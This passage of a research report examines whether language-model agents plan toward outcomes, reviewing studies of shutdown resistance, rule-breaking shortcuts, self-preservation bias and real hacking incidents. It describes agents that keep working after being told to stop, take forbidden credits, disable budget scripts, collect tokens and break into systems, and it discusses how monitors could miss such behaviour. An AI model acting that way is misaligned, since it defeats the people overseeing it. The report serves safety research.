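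An agent can also have a relevant fact and fail to act on it, like the agents that moved files listed as locked. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which their agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

Current agents clearly contain a lot of information about the consequences of actions, and Richens and colleagues' theorem gives a further reason to expect this of any agent that succeeds at a wide range of multi-stage goals. Their choices probably draw on this information most of the time, since it is hard to see how else a model could complete unfamiliar tasks in a terminal. But their design doesn't guarantee this, as it does in a planner like MuZero, which can't choose a move without using its predictions.

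### Getting results

The outcome-optimization reading requires only that the agent reliably succeed, and the best agents do so on standard tests of computer work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites StateM, which reached 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult, realistic tasks done by typing commands. StateM reached this score by improving the scaffold, the software around the language model, so the score reflects the whole agent and not just the model.

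Ward and colleagues note that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of tasks leading models can reliably complete is doubling every few months. Without written reasoning, it doubles only about once a year. If both trends continue, agents will depend more and more on written reasoning for their longest tasks. Written reasoning is where they can most easily compare plans, so success at long tasks would then be better evidence of explicit search in these agents than in a small agent with a table of values.

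An agent may be able to do a task without doing it reliably. Che and colleagues' best copy completed 37% of its ALFWorld attempts, but given 64 attempts at each task, it solved 84% of them at least once. Leading agents are far more reliable than this small model, but the same gap may reappear on tasks at the edge of their ability. Benchmarks also consist of tasks that somebody has set and can score, so a high score is weak evidence of what an agent would do to secure a good outcome when someone tries to switch it off.

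The table gives a verdict on each reading for language-model agents in late 2026. Much of the evidence on how these agents choose comes from models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading models, so confidence in the verdicts is lower than the experiments alone would suggest.

| Reading | Do current agents satisfy it? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit search, in written reasoning | Yes, for some decisions, and the conclusion often drives the action | Moderate |
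| Explicit search, inside the network | Some models plan a few words ahead, but there is little evidence that they compare the results of actions | Low |
| Explicit search, in the scaffold | Yes, if the scaffold predicts the results of several actions and chooses by them | High |
| Predictive knowledge | Yes, though the knowledge is patchy and some choices ignore it | High that agents have it, moderate that it guides most choices |
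| Outcome optimization | Yes, on tasks like those in training and benchmarks | High for such tasks, low for unfamiliar situations |

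## What do shutdown and power-seeking tests on language models show?

An agent that keeps working after being told to stop may have compared plans and picked one in which it survives (explicit search). It may just know that it can't finish its task once it is off (predictive knowledge). Or it may have a trained habit of finishing tasks, regardless of what stopping would lead to. Only the outcome-optimization reading covers such a habit. Small reinforcement learners can pick up habits like this, and developers reward language models many times for completing tasks.

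Most tests record only whether the agent stopped, and any of these explanations could produce the same result. We learn more from tests that vary the situation and check whether the behaviour changes.

### A shutdown warning during a maths test

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt ranked shutdown above every other instruction.

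Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied in July 2025 with Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the user told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| It may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
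| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

These figures count a run as a failure if Gemini even looked through its files before complying, so the 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's results. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original prompt was ambiguous, because the user asked for answers to all the problems and also asked the model to accept a shutdown that made this impossible, without saying which mattered more.

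The last row of the table is the most useful for choosing between explanations. The shutdown is as final as before, but it no longer stops the model from finishing its task. A model that valued survival for its own sake should sometimes have resisted. Gemini never did in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of resistance in that setting is probably below 0.3%. However, the row doesn't distinguish between the three readings. A planner, an agent that knows stopping prevents completion, and a model with a habit of finishing tasks would all be expected to accept shutdown when no task remains.

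Gemini's written reasoning is more helpful. Whenever it failed to comply at once in the version with the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned a need to complete its main task or avoid losing its work. If that text reflects what drove the action, it suggests that Gemini was acting on a prediction of what the shutdown would do rather than from blind habit. The reasoning also raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of the much rarer failures with one. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate such cases, makes the general point that a worrying action can come from something as benign as confusion.

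A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the behaviour was still instrumental convergence. The commenter argued that the model recognised that shutdown would interfere with its goal, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this consideration. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which shutdown would stop the current task, from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might instil, and said the narrow form was enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no real difference, because an agent only has to notice that the same reasoning applies to many other tasks.

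Both sides of this exchange assume the model knows that shutdown would stop its task. They disagree about how far that knowledge carries over to other situations, which a test with a single task can't settle.

### Interrupting agents at work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and asked models to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (problems in real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (difficult jobs done by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They gave each of seven models six different requests at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

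A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that proved the request to stop came from its trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a model as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or issued more commands for the task. They blocked those commands, so no model continued the task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
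| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

The model sometimes didn't comply even after the signature check had confirmed the request. These cases made up 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. Some of these were probably slips. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a usable label, the model accepted the request in words and then picked "postpone".

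Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks with no way to verify the request. On Terminal-Bench, the published non-compliance rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. But the runs without verification counted every reply that didn't stop, postpone or refuse as non-compliant, whereas the main runs put empty and malformed replies in a separate category. A fairer comparison is how often each model failed, for any reason, to register a stop.

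| Model | SWE-bench, with verification | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with verification | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6% | 8.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4% | 16.0% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
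| Fable 5 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

On this measure, removing verification roughly doubles the average, from 3.2% to 6.6% on SWE-bench and from 9.7% to 17.3% on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek's figure instead falls sharply on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because it had trouble with the more complicated reply format.

Some models obey shutdown requests whose source they can't verify. Biyani and colleagues planted 32 unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. Gemini stopped for 26 of them, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. Some of the compliance in these tests may therefore come from a readiness to obey any text that looks like an order. A model with that readiness would score well on a shutdown test whether or not it had a reason to stay on.

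The effect of timing depended on the setting. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, and on SWE-chat it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. The rise on SWE-bench fits a planner, which gains more from a few extra minutes when the work is almost done. It also fits an agent that simply knows it is close to finishing, or a habit that grows stronger near the end of a task. Much of the fall on Terminal-Bench came from Qwen, which often dismissed early requests as suspicious but rarely did so with late ones.

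A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Accepts the request but postpones | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
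| Reads the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

An agent that puts the task first, or wants a moment to submit a finished repair, evidently knows that stopping would interfere with its work. This supports the predictive-knowledge reading for those cases, although a stated reason may not be the real one. The responses with no reason look more like habit, because the agent just went on with its technical work, but they could equally come from a model that weighed the request without writing anything down. We also can't use the labels to rule out a concern for survival, because no category covered the agent's own survival and a response that mentioned it would probably have been labeled "other".

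One of the six requests comes close to testing whether the usefulness of finishing the task affects compliance. The agent was told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use its changes, so there was nothing to gain from finishing. Non-compliance was lowest for this request in all three settings, at 0.5%, 1.1% and 0.3%. An agent with only a habit of finishing should have continued, while a planner or an agent that understood the situation should have stopped.

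The evidence is weak, though, because the requests also differed in tone, apparent source and urgency, and Biyani and colleagues treat the ranking as descriptive only. In the runs without verification, a request from a "human overseer" had the lowest rates, 0.9% and 3.1%, compared with 3.1% and 5.1% for the cancelled task. That request gave the agent no reason to think its work had become useless, so usefulness can't explain the low rates.

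### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested usefulness more directly. They built seven small workplaces in a computer terminal, where an agent had to do one of the following:

- validate an audit report;
- keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall;
- submit a computing job before a deadline;
- continue a software release during maintenance;
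- save a training run before cost controls ended it;
- submit analyses before the machine closed down;
- answer support tickets and hand over to the next shift.

Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with shutdown controls. In most versions, company policy forbade the shortcut. Ten models attempted each version of each task three times and took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The table gives the number of cases for each version, calculated from the published totals and differences.

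| Version of the task | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Forbidden, with monitoring | 6 |
| Policy vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, success critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, success critical and described in existential terms | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

When the shortcut was permitted, the agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it didn't. Their choices evidently depended on whether it would help, as expected of a planner or an agent with predictive knowledge. Agents that used any available tool out of habit would have taken it about equally often in both versions. A more refined habit is harder to rule out, since training may have reinforced actions that *look* like the ones that usually help. Taking a permitted shortcut isn't disobedience, so the comparison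 is better evidence of how these agents choose than of when they will break a rule.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. In most of these cases the agent tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut when that failed. For example, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took the credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. This pattern fits all three explanations. A planner would move on to its next-best plan, an agent with predictive knowledge would see that the shortcut works, and an agent with a habit of trying things until the task is done would also end up taking the shortcut.

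Making success critical, however, changed nothing. An agent that weighed the benefit of success against the downside of breaking a rule should break it more often when success matters more. With only four cases in each version, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but it provides no evidence of such weighing. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues likewise found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users' interests.

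A much larger experiment found less sensitivity to consequences. For *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute collected 628,653 responses from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. They independently varied twelve features of the situation. Six were strategic features, such as a threat to replace the AI, which instrumental convergence suggests should matter. The other six included instructions to act independently and the date of the scenario. The two groups explained the models' unsanctioned behaviour about equally well, and the importance of strategic features didn't rise or fall with model capability.

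Whether an unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose made little difference to the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the behaviour isn't strongly driven by consequences. A trained response to prominent features of the scene would explain the result better than a plan would. But the researchers concede that their hints about whether an action would work were often subtle, and they don't know what the models believed. The agents in "Instrumental Choices" could inspect the tools and files themselves, so they may have had a clearer idea of what would help.

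### How much can these tests support?

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future systems probably will too unless developers intervene. He objects to the further conclusion that they will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In June 2026 he gave four reasons why the Palisade study, which he considered the most comprehensive available, falls far short of supporting it:

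- Nothing in the study put anyone at risk of significant harm, let alone catastrophe.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The resistance that remained after the researchers added instructions came largely from one model of the thirteen, Grok 4.
- The Google DeepMind experiments removed the resistance by making the instructions clearer.

"ShutdownMod" appeared a few months later and weakens some of these points. It covers 150 tasks and sessions, and models sometimes still fail to comply after confirming a plain order to stop, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the non-compliance. But three of the seven models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, account for more than 90% of the non-compliance in the main runs.

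The strongest of Thorstad's reasons is still that the tests lack serious stakes. An agent that finishes a bug fix before stopping may not be inclined to keep going when people would die as a result. The lack of stakes also makes the low rates less reassuring, because an agent that readily abandons a bug fix might not abandon a goal it cared about more. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and only how agents respond after receiving a shutdown request. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score as fully compliant.

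### Tests that would separate the explanations

Existing results suggest that agents often know what stopping would do, but it is unclear how much this knowledge controls their behaviour and whether they compare plans. Three changes to the tests would help answer these questions, because the explanations predict different results.

| Change | An agent that compares plans in writing | An agent that uses knowledge without comparing plans | An agent with a habit of finishing |
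|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent will finish the work after the shutdown | Resists less | Resists less | Carries on as before |
| The shutdown mechanism is unfamiliar | Resists if it can work out what the mechanism does | Resists if the mechanism resembles ones it knows | Carries on working but does nothing about the mechanism |
| The agent can't reason in text | Resists less, mainly in unfamiliar cases | Changes little | Changes little |

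To test whether staying on matters to an agent, researchers could send it the same verified request in two versions, one in which another agent takes over the saved work and one in which the work is lost. They could separately vary whether the agent keeps running. An agent that resists only when the work would be lost is protecting the task. If it resists shutdown even when the work is safe, it is more plausible that it cares about its own survival.

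This resembles the devaluation test for habits. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes two ways to run such a test on a language-model agent. Researchers first train the agent to earn some outcome. They can then tell it the outcome is now worthless, or stop rewarding the outcome in a separate phase without telling it. According to the paper, behaviour alone reveals little in such simple tasks, because an agent can solve them in many ways.

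To test whether an agent can respond to a danger that its training never covered, such as the robot's new off switch on the opposite wall, researchers could invent a shutdown procedure. They would avoid the usual words for stopping, and the agent could learn what the procedure does only by combining facts from different documents. As a control, they could add a procedure that has an alarming name but does nothing. An agent that reacts only to the alarming name is responding to words. Working out what the real procedure does must involve knowledge of consequences, and if the facts are new and numerous enough, some kind of search is the most likely explanation.

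In one early result, two models showed more self-preservation bias when they wrote out less reasoning, which goes against what we would expect from an explicit planner. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the current system and once as the replacement, with the same performance figures. The researchers counted it as self-preservation bias if the model recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Qwen3-8B did so in 41.6% of scenarios when it reasoned first and in 85.6% when it didn't. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot.

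If these models had favoured themselves because they had worked out that survival was useful, they should have done so less when they reasoned less. The result looks more like a quick tendency to side with the assigned role, which reasoning partly corrects. However, the models only made recommendations in a made-up scenario, and none took any action to stay on. Migliarini and colleagues also note that reasoning may help a model recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. In shutdown tests, a model that can't reason in text may also get worse at following instructions of any kind, so researchers would need to compare its response to shutdown requests with its response to equally demanding requests unrelated to shutdown.

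Resolving some of the remaining uncertainty requires looking inside the network, since an agent may compare plans without writing them down. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether classifiers can read goal-relevant information from an agent's internal activity before and after it reasons. The same method could show whether the agent represents the consequences of shutdown before it writes anything. Researchers would then have to alter that representation to see whether the agent's choice changes, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

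Any of these experiments will be difficult while resistance is rare. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour at first and had to adjust their scenarios until some appeared. They warn that if researchers tune a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the original scenario was selected for its unusually high rate of misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this bias by tuning on random combinations of features.

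The alternative is to keep the scenarios unchanged and run them many more times. Suppose an agent resists shutdown in 1% of runs, but in only 0.5% when its survival is made useless. Researchers would need about 4,700 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level.

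## How does each reading change the risk assessment of current agents?

Suppose a company wants an agent that can do a skilled programmer's day of work without help. It puts a language model trained to predict text in a scaffold with a terminal and a notes file, then trains it with policy gradients on software tasks of about that length. A program scores each attempt by running tests on the finished code. The company then lets the agent work overnight on the company's systems, where a script runs at midnight and halts any job that has used up its allowance. The agent has found a password that would let it raise the allowance.

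The incentive claim holds on every reading, because more running time would help the agent finish its task. The readings differ on whether the power-seeking arguments give any reason to expect the agent to use the password, and on what the company should check.

### Reading the agent's plans

On the explicit-search reading, the arguments apply only if the agent compares ways of dealing with the budget limit, in writing or inside its network, before it acts. This reading gives the catastrophe claim the most support because search helps an agent put together long, unfamiliar plans, although using one password takes very little search.

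Reasoning records in which the agent never considers getting around the script could reassure the company, but it would first have to show that the reasoning drives the agent's actions. It should also check how well the agent does day-long tasks without written reasoning. If the agent does them nearly as well, such records offer little reassurance. A written plan to keep access after the job ended would be alarming even if the agent never carried it out.

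To lower the risk, a second model could read each plan before the scaffold carries it out. The company should keep that model's verdicts out of the training score, or the agent could raise its score by leaving the bad parts out of its written plans. This is hard to stick to. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

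### Testing what the agent does with its knowledge

The agent almost certainly qualifies as model-based on the predictive-knowledge reading. It learned from text what passwords and budget scripts do, and it can read this script's code. It could recognise the problem and raise the allowance without listing any alternatives. This reading supports the behaviour claim most, but it also gives some support to the catastrophe claim, depending on how well the agent can predict what people would do to stop it.

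Clean reasoning records are now much less reassuring, because the agent can act on what it knows without writing down a plan. The company would learn more by varying the facts between test runs. In some runs the password would save the job, in others it would be useless, and in some the agent would have good reason to think nobody was watching. It would be reassuring if the agent left the password alone even after correctly working out that using it would help and that nobody would notice.

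An agent that used the password only in those circumstances would be more worrying than one that tried every password it found. People would soon notice what the second agent was doing, while the first would pass any test it recognised as a test.

The company could try to limit what the agent knows about its own oversight by keeping descriptions of monitoring and shutdown procedures out of its training data and files. That is difficult with a coding agent, which has to read the company's code to do its job. Running the budget script on a machine that none of the agent's passwords give access to would probably be easier, and it would help on the other two readings too.

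### Checking what training rewarded

On the outcome-optimization reading, the agent counts as model-based on tasks like those it trained on, and perhaps on others. This supports a limited form of the behaviour claim, in which the agent does whatever raised its score in training. The catastrophe claim gains the least support, because the agent's habits would have to extend far beyond its training tasks.

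The most useful evidence is therefore in the training tasks. Suppose these included a similar budget script, and the agent disabled it in two of a group of eight attempts. Both of those attempts finished and scored 1. Of the other six, three finished in time and scored 1, and the script halted the other three, which scored 0. The average score is 0.625. The two attempts that disabled the script each scored 0.375 above that, while the other six scored 0.125 below it on average, so training pushes the agent towards disabling the script, although nobody meant to reward that.

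The company could leave the three halted attempts out of the calculation. The remaining five all scored 1, so none of them would differ from the average, and training would no longer favour disabling the script. This is similar to recording a halt as a forced action in Q-learning. But training would then maximize the average score of the unhalted attempts, and an agent could raise that average by getting itself halted whenever it was about to fail. Halting attempts at random times, whatever the agent was doing, would prevent this.

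It would be reassuring if an audit found that extra access and extra time never raised the training score, especially if the agent also behaved well in many unfamiliar situations. An agent that collected passwords it had no use for would be alarming, because the habit might appear in any situation. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which work much like passwords, during an internal pilot. Any of the three readings could explain this if the tokens helped with the model's tasks, but habit would be the most likely explanation if they didn't.

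### Weighing the readings

Someone who is unsure which reading is right can give each one a weight. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reading | Weight | Chance that the agent qualifies | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Predictive knowledge | 50% | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Outcome optimization | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.75 |

Someone certain of the explicit-search reading would estimate 0.3 instead of 0.75. If the company added a scaffold that simulated several actions before every step, the chance in the first row would rise to nearly 1. The total would rise only to 0.89, but the estimate of someone certain of the explicit-search reading would more than triple.

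The 0.75 is the chance that the power-seeking arguments apply to the agent, not the chance of a catastrophe or even the chance that the agent uses the password. A catastrophe would also require that the agent's goals favour taking power on balance, that it gets an opportunity, that it can succeed and that the safeguards fail.

The weights can also depend on the claim. Search matters more for the catastrophe claim, so someone might use weights of 50%, 40% and 10% for it, which give 0.59.

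With these numbers, switching readings changes the answer by at most a factor of three. Estimates of the later steps vary much more, so the choice of reading probably matters less for the overall probability than for where the company looks for evidence. But this assumes that the later steps are equally likely on each reading, which is doubtful because an agent that searches well is also more likely to succeed.

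### Does pretraining hold power-seeking back?

The outcome-optimization row treats the agent's training as a single process. But according to an argument from May 2026, a general pull towards power comes only from reinforcement learning, not from the pretraining before it, in which the network learns to predict text.

A model writing its own text could make its next words easier to predict by writing something dull and repetitive. Pretraining never rewards this, because somebody else wrote the text the model learns from and the earlier words in each passage are fixed. For the same reason, it doesn't reward a model for acquiring more computers so that it can predict better. The model may imitate a power-hungry person when that fits the text. But instrumental convergence concerns what is useful for reaching goals, and pretraining doesn't reward the model for the effects of its words.

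Reinforcement learning with policy gradients credits an action at nine in the morning for a success at five in the afternoon. On this argument, the tendency to seek power should grow as developers spend a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning, set longer tasks, and choose tasks that need more general problem-solving. The early signs would be mild, such as an agent that resists distraction or begins a job by logging in to the servers it will need.

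Pretraining still provides protection against power-seeking. It comes first and seems to have a deeper effect, and an agent rarely loses points on a maths problem by behaving like a decent, helpful assistant. But agents that pursue results over long periods are valuable, so developers will probably train them enough to overcome this protection. It should already be weakening in systems like the coding agent, which works on day-long tasks.

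This argument seems to use the outcome-optimization reading. Its predictions about the agent's behavior are based on what training rewards, whether or not the agent compares plans. One of these predictions is that a concern with results will carry over from one task to another.

One reply is that pretraining supplies the knowledge, though not the motive. The coding agent knows what the password does because it learned from a vast amount of text. On the predictive-knowledge reading, pretraining has therefore already provided much of what the power-seeking arguments need, and a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to put that knowledge to use. The buffer could then be smaller than a comparison of computing budgets suggests.

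However, tasks don't necessarily reward power just because they are long. In a sealed programming environment, an agent may be rewarded for getting permissions but not for gaining influence over people, and reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior the agent tries. The worry would be greater if developers trained agents in real businesses, where gaining influence does earn reward. Developers can also teach restraint by penalizing agents for getting access that the task didn't need. It is unclear whether restraint learned this way would generalize as well as the pursuit of results does.

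Developers appear to take the concern seriously. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. She adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models only to do well on those tests.

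### Are language agents safer than the alternative?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language-model agents make a catastrophe much less likely than agents that learn everything from a numerical reward do. The language-model agents they had in mind keep their beliefs, goals and plans as sentences in a file and use a language model to reason about them.

In one example, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red block over instead. A language agent would get the instruction in English and would distinguish flipping a block from stacking it. It would also treat keys only as a means of opening boxes, so it wouldn't keep collecting keys it had no use for. And because its plans are in English, people or weaker AI systems could read them and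 stop the agent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, each of which is the probability of a step given the earlier steps and the development of artificial general intelligence. They offer two estimates of how much language agents might lower these probabilities.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
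| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

They describe the overall effect as a reduction of about one order of magnitude, but the table shows reductions of 200-fold and about fivefold. They find precise probabilities hard to assign and offer both versions only as illustrations. Their case seems closest to the explicit-search reading. The danger lies mainly in the plans an agent makes, so it matters a great deal that people can read those plans.

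But the coding agent belongs to both of the kinds Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared. It gets its tasks in English, but a numerical reward shaped its responses. It may understand that "fix the bug" doesn't mean "change the tests", and still have learned to change the tests because that raised its reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly foresaw this. They warned that developers would turn to reinforcement learning if language agents fell behind, and suggested confining it to modules for narrow tasks, but the company in the example used it to train the whole model.

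They also considered a language model with secret goals and thought it would find them hard to pursue, partly because nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent. That reason no longer holds for a coding agent that used a terminal throughout its training. They also pointed out that the model would have to store any long-term plan in a memory that people can read, which is still largely true of an agent whose weights stay fixed while it works. Their proposal to have a weaker model grade each plan for danger is also still good, to the extent that the written plan controls what the agent does.

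An agent that can tell means from ends is less likely to value power for its own sake, and valuing power that way is one way a habit learned in training could become dangerous. But Bostrom's argument depends on this same ability. An agent that knows a password is only a means will ignore it when it is useless, but has a reason to take it when it is useful. So this ability makes language agents look safer on the outcome-optimization reading, but not on the predictive-knowledge reading.

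### What Anthropic's assessments rest on

Companies assess their agents without choosing between the readings, but much of their evidence fits one reading better than another. The matches suggested here between evidence and readings are this report's interpretation, since neither Anthropic nor its reviewers use these terms.

In the February report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low. Part of its case fits the outcome-optimization reading. Anthropic considered its reinforcement-learning tasks too narrow to give much direct encouragement to power-seeking, and it did not use extremely long or real-world tasks. To check this, it gave the training code to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each environment was to encourage power-seeking or broad attempts to change the world. Anthropic told the model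 to look for rewards that favoured avoiding shutdown. The check missed a few environments, but none of the others scored above 18.

This is the right kind of evidence for that reading, but it depends on the judgement of a closely related model. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had no precise definition of "narrow". The argument would be harder to defend for the coding agent's day-long tasks.

Other parts of the February case fit the other readings. Anthropic argued that the model had limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans or to reason without leaving readable traces, which is reassuring mainly on the explicit-search reading. Anthropic also tested for a "coherent" misaligned goal, one the model would pursue flexibly in very different situations while hiding it, and found no sign of one. Such a goal would require the model to know what its actions lead to.

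Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose. One misbehaved inconsistently across settings, and others readily admitted lying when pressed. This looks more like bad habits than the pursuit of power. But Anthropic considered its case weaker for misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and an agent that recognised a rare opportunity might misbehave only in such contexts.

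The ratings have become less favourable since then. For Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to mid-July, rates the misalignment risk as low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to reason or act harmfully without monitoring detecting it. Many of the later claims depend on this one.

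That argument works best if dangerous behaviour requires deliberation, as it does on the explicit-search reading. An agent that has to work out a long plan and make several attempts will probably leave traces, but one that sees what a password is for and uses it in a single command leaves far fewer.

Mowshowitz broadly accepts the overall rating but objects to much of the reasoning. He doubts that a model would be much less dangerous if it misbehaved only when it was confident that nobody was testing it, or when it had a lot to gain, than if it misbehaved everywhere. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice such misbehavior. Its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and the company found out only through a later review.

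Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports two searches for such incidents. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The second covered about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Incidents of this kind therefore seem to be rare. But the second search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

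In all four incidents, the models had been wrongly told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, which may explain some of what they did. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Its usual safeguards against hacking were off, as in the other four incidents.

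Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The narrowness of training tasks is therefore less reassuring, because a task too narrow to teach an agent to seek power over the world can still teach it to break into systems that stand in the way of a high score. This is worrying on the outcome-optimization reading, but it is far from being evidence for the catastrophe claim.

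In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

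An argument from limited capabilities doesn't depend on any of the three readings. If an agent can't disempower humanity, it doesn't matter whether it would have tried through search, through knowledge or from habit. The argument blocks the catastrophe claim but not the behaviour claim, so it is compatible with the incidents. It would weaken on all three readings as the agents improved.

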